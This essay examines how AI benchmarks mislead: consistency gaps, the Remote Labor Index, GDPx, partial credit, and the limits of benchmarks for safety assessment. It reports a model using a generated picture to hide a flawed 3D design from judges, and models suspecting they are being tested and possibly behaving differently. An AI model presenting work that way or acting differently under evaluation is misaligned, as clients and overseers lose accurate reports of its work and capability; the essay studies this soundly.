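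The real average lies between the two extremes, so mistakes cluster. A model with 97% accuracy would give about 65 wrong answers out of 2,176. At the average consistency score, these would fall in about 19 of the 136 families, three or four to a family. Clustered mistakes are better for users than scattered ones, because users can learn which kinds of task to check. The main one is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols.

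Weaker models show a much larger gap. Across all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. A model with a gap near the top of that range can do nearly every task sometimes but can't be relied on for most of them.

The first filter makes these failures look more common than they are, as a similar filter did on Humanity's Last Exam, so the results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The standard for people is also looser than the one for models. Even if most people can complete a task, a given person may not do so 16 times out of 16, and a bored person would slip occasionally too.

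Consistency is also a problem on professional tasks. Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent test has models work out figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as California's Medicaid spending on medical transport. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the mistakes independent, that would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, a score that on its own would make the model look more dependable than it is.

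### The Remote Labor Index

Some newer benchmarks use whole assignments that somebody was paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An AI system gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of attempts that succeed. The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

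In October 2025 the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026 the reported rate for Claude Fable 5.2 was 41.3%, which would be 99 projects. Mowshowitz takes that jump as proof that the model can handle work that AI previously could not do, but discusses it among Anthropic's official results. The figure therefore seems to be the developer's own, which is weaker evidence than a result from the benchmark's makers.

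Better models explain only part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the mid-2026 tests, describes a new harness in which a second agent acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, so some of Fable 5's lead may come from its larger budget. But its tokens cost more, so the larger budget didn't necessarily buy three times as much work.

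An AI system can match a professional on this index without scoring 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, judges would prefer each freelancer's work about equally often. With ties counted as successes, the second freelancer would score somewhat above 50%. The same reasoning gives about 60% for OpenAI's GDPval, where about 21% of comparisons were ties. On that assumption, 41.3% is closer to human parity than it looks. A second freelancer's actual score could be quite different, because Mazeika and colleagues used only projects that a professional had completed successfully, and clients sometimes reject a freelancer's work.

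The index also omits much of what freelancers do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical work, waiting for results, or talking to people, including clients.

The index is expensive because it relies on human judges, and AI judges can't yet replace them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice the flaws, and AI systems are bad at this kind of work with professional software.

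### Agents' Last Exam, GDPx and the all-or-nothing score

OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but the scores include partial credit for assignments that a model doesn't finish correctly. Partial credit can make a system look much more capable than a client would find it. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of everyday computer tasks, Mowshowitz lists Fable 5.2 at 89% with partial credit and 55% when only complete success counts.

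The gap is wider on office projects. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, hides the information for each task among thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details found only by combining several sources, and a busy manager would find those errors harder to spot.

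GDPx covers eleven fields that its makers consider the most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12% at the benchmark's launch on 2 November. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, so 12% is no longer the top score.

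Without a score for experts, nobody can tell how far a score of 12% is from expert level. The tasks came from 14 specialist data companies, and the launch article describes how much expertise it takes to write a task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The low scores are therefore partly a result of the design. A finance specialist from a different part of the industry might also score close to zero.

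| Test | What counts as success | Best result found | Source of the result | Were people measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as the freelancer's, in the view of human judges | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Apparently Anthropic | One professional per project, who sets the standard |
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial credit on long assignments | GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | OpenAI | No score known |
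| GDPx | Success on tasks from specialist data companies | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5, at launch | SemiAnalysis, the test's maker | No score known |
| AA-Briefcase | Every criterion met | 3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis, the test's maker | No score known |

The percentages in the table can't be compared with each other, because each test has its own tasks and its own rule for success.

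### The case for taking the scores seriously

Saturated scores are still informative. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if each score reflected only preparation for that test. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) examined 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, several of them from MMLU, and found that the abilities they measured were related. Psychologists treat the same pattern in people as evidence of general intelligence.

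For machines, the pattern could reflect "achievement" rather than general intelligence, a possibility raised in the study's subtitle. A model trained on more text of every kind will improve on every test, just as a student who studies harder will get better marks in all subjects.

The general pattern also has exceptions. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small for an index whose margins of error can span several points, so they only qualify the general pattern.

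Benchmark rankings seem to carry over to paid work to some extent. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest on SWE-bench Pro, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the three models finished in the same order on the Remote Labor Index. Three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. The scores themselves differed widely, with Fable 5 at about 80% on the coding tasks and 16% on the freelance projects. A benchmark may therefore rank models fairly well while being a very poor measure of how much of a job they can do.

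Recent research results are stronger evidence of ability than any exam score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics. Help Net Security explains that both involve holographic duality, the idea that a quantum theory without gravity can describe certain universes that have it. Physicists had known since 1983 that black holes form abruptly when large universes of this kind heat up. A 2003 calculation for very small universes was too laborious to finish. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 completed it largely on its own and found an abrupt change there too. For the other problem, the model found the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity.

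Anthropic also reports that its models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that they rewrote it in a language that a computer can check. According to Mowshowitz, this took a team of 1,000 agents. Because a computer can check the proof, this claim is easier to verify than the physics results, though mathematicians had already proved the theorem.

These are a company's claims about its product, and companies don't usually publish a list of the problems their models failed to solve. The successes are still evidence that high scores reflect more than test-taking, but they don't show that the model has a researcher's judgement. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant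 and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work.

### What safety assessment loses

Safety assessors often use benchmarks to establish what a model can't do. If making a weapon requires a certain skill, and a model fails simple tests of that skill, it probably can't guide someone through making the weapon. Even a near-perfect score on those tests doesn't show that it can, because making the weapon may require many other skills.

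A low score puts an upper limit on what a model knows only if the model tried and was free to answer. Refusals lowered the GDPx scores in biology and cybersecurity, so the models may know more than those scores show. Models may also behave differently if they think somebody is testing them. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result.

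In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks, which left too few hard ones to measure its limit precisely. METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours, more than a week of work.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the same model, Opus 4.6. One of its safety thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to rule this out for earlier models, so the company asked 16 of its researchers instead. They said the model couldn't do the job.

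This leads to the forecast that, at the current pace of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. Some cybersecurity tests are already close to that point. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, according to Help Net Security. Models still score very low on some other tests, but failing a legal assignment is little evidence that a model can't help someone make biological weapons.

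Harder tests would help for a while, but they are slow and expensive to build. In 2024 many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost about $100,000. METR's human baselines on 50 new tasks would cost an estimated $1 million.

Uplift studies, a proposed alternative to exams, measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. They assess the real danger more directly than an exam does, but they can take months, by which time developers may have released a stronger model. Anthropic ran a shorter exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on biological problems. Mowshowitz reports that 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of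 10 for feasibility.

Even with results like these, the developer has to decide what level of ability is dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model below the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though "with some uncertainty". The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have changed its mind.

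Assessors can also survey experts or ask forecasters. Outside forecasters may not know enough about the newest models, and the public has reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Independent auditors with access to a company's internal information would avoid both problems if people trust them, but people may still disagree about the results. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks this estimate undermines Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research.

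Another proposal is to replace exam questions with problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. These need no human baseline, and there is no official answer for a model to have memorised. Testers can give a new batch to several models at once and compare them fairly. But each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution, which later models may then be trained on.
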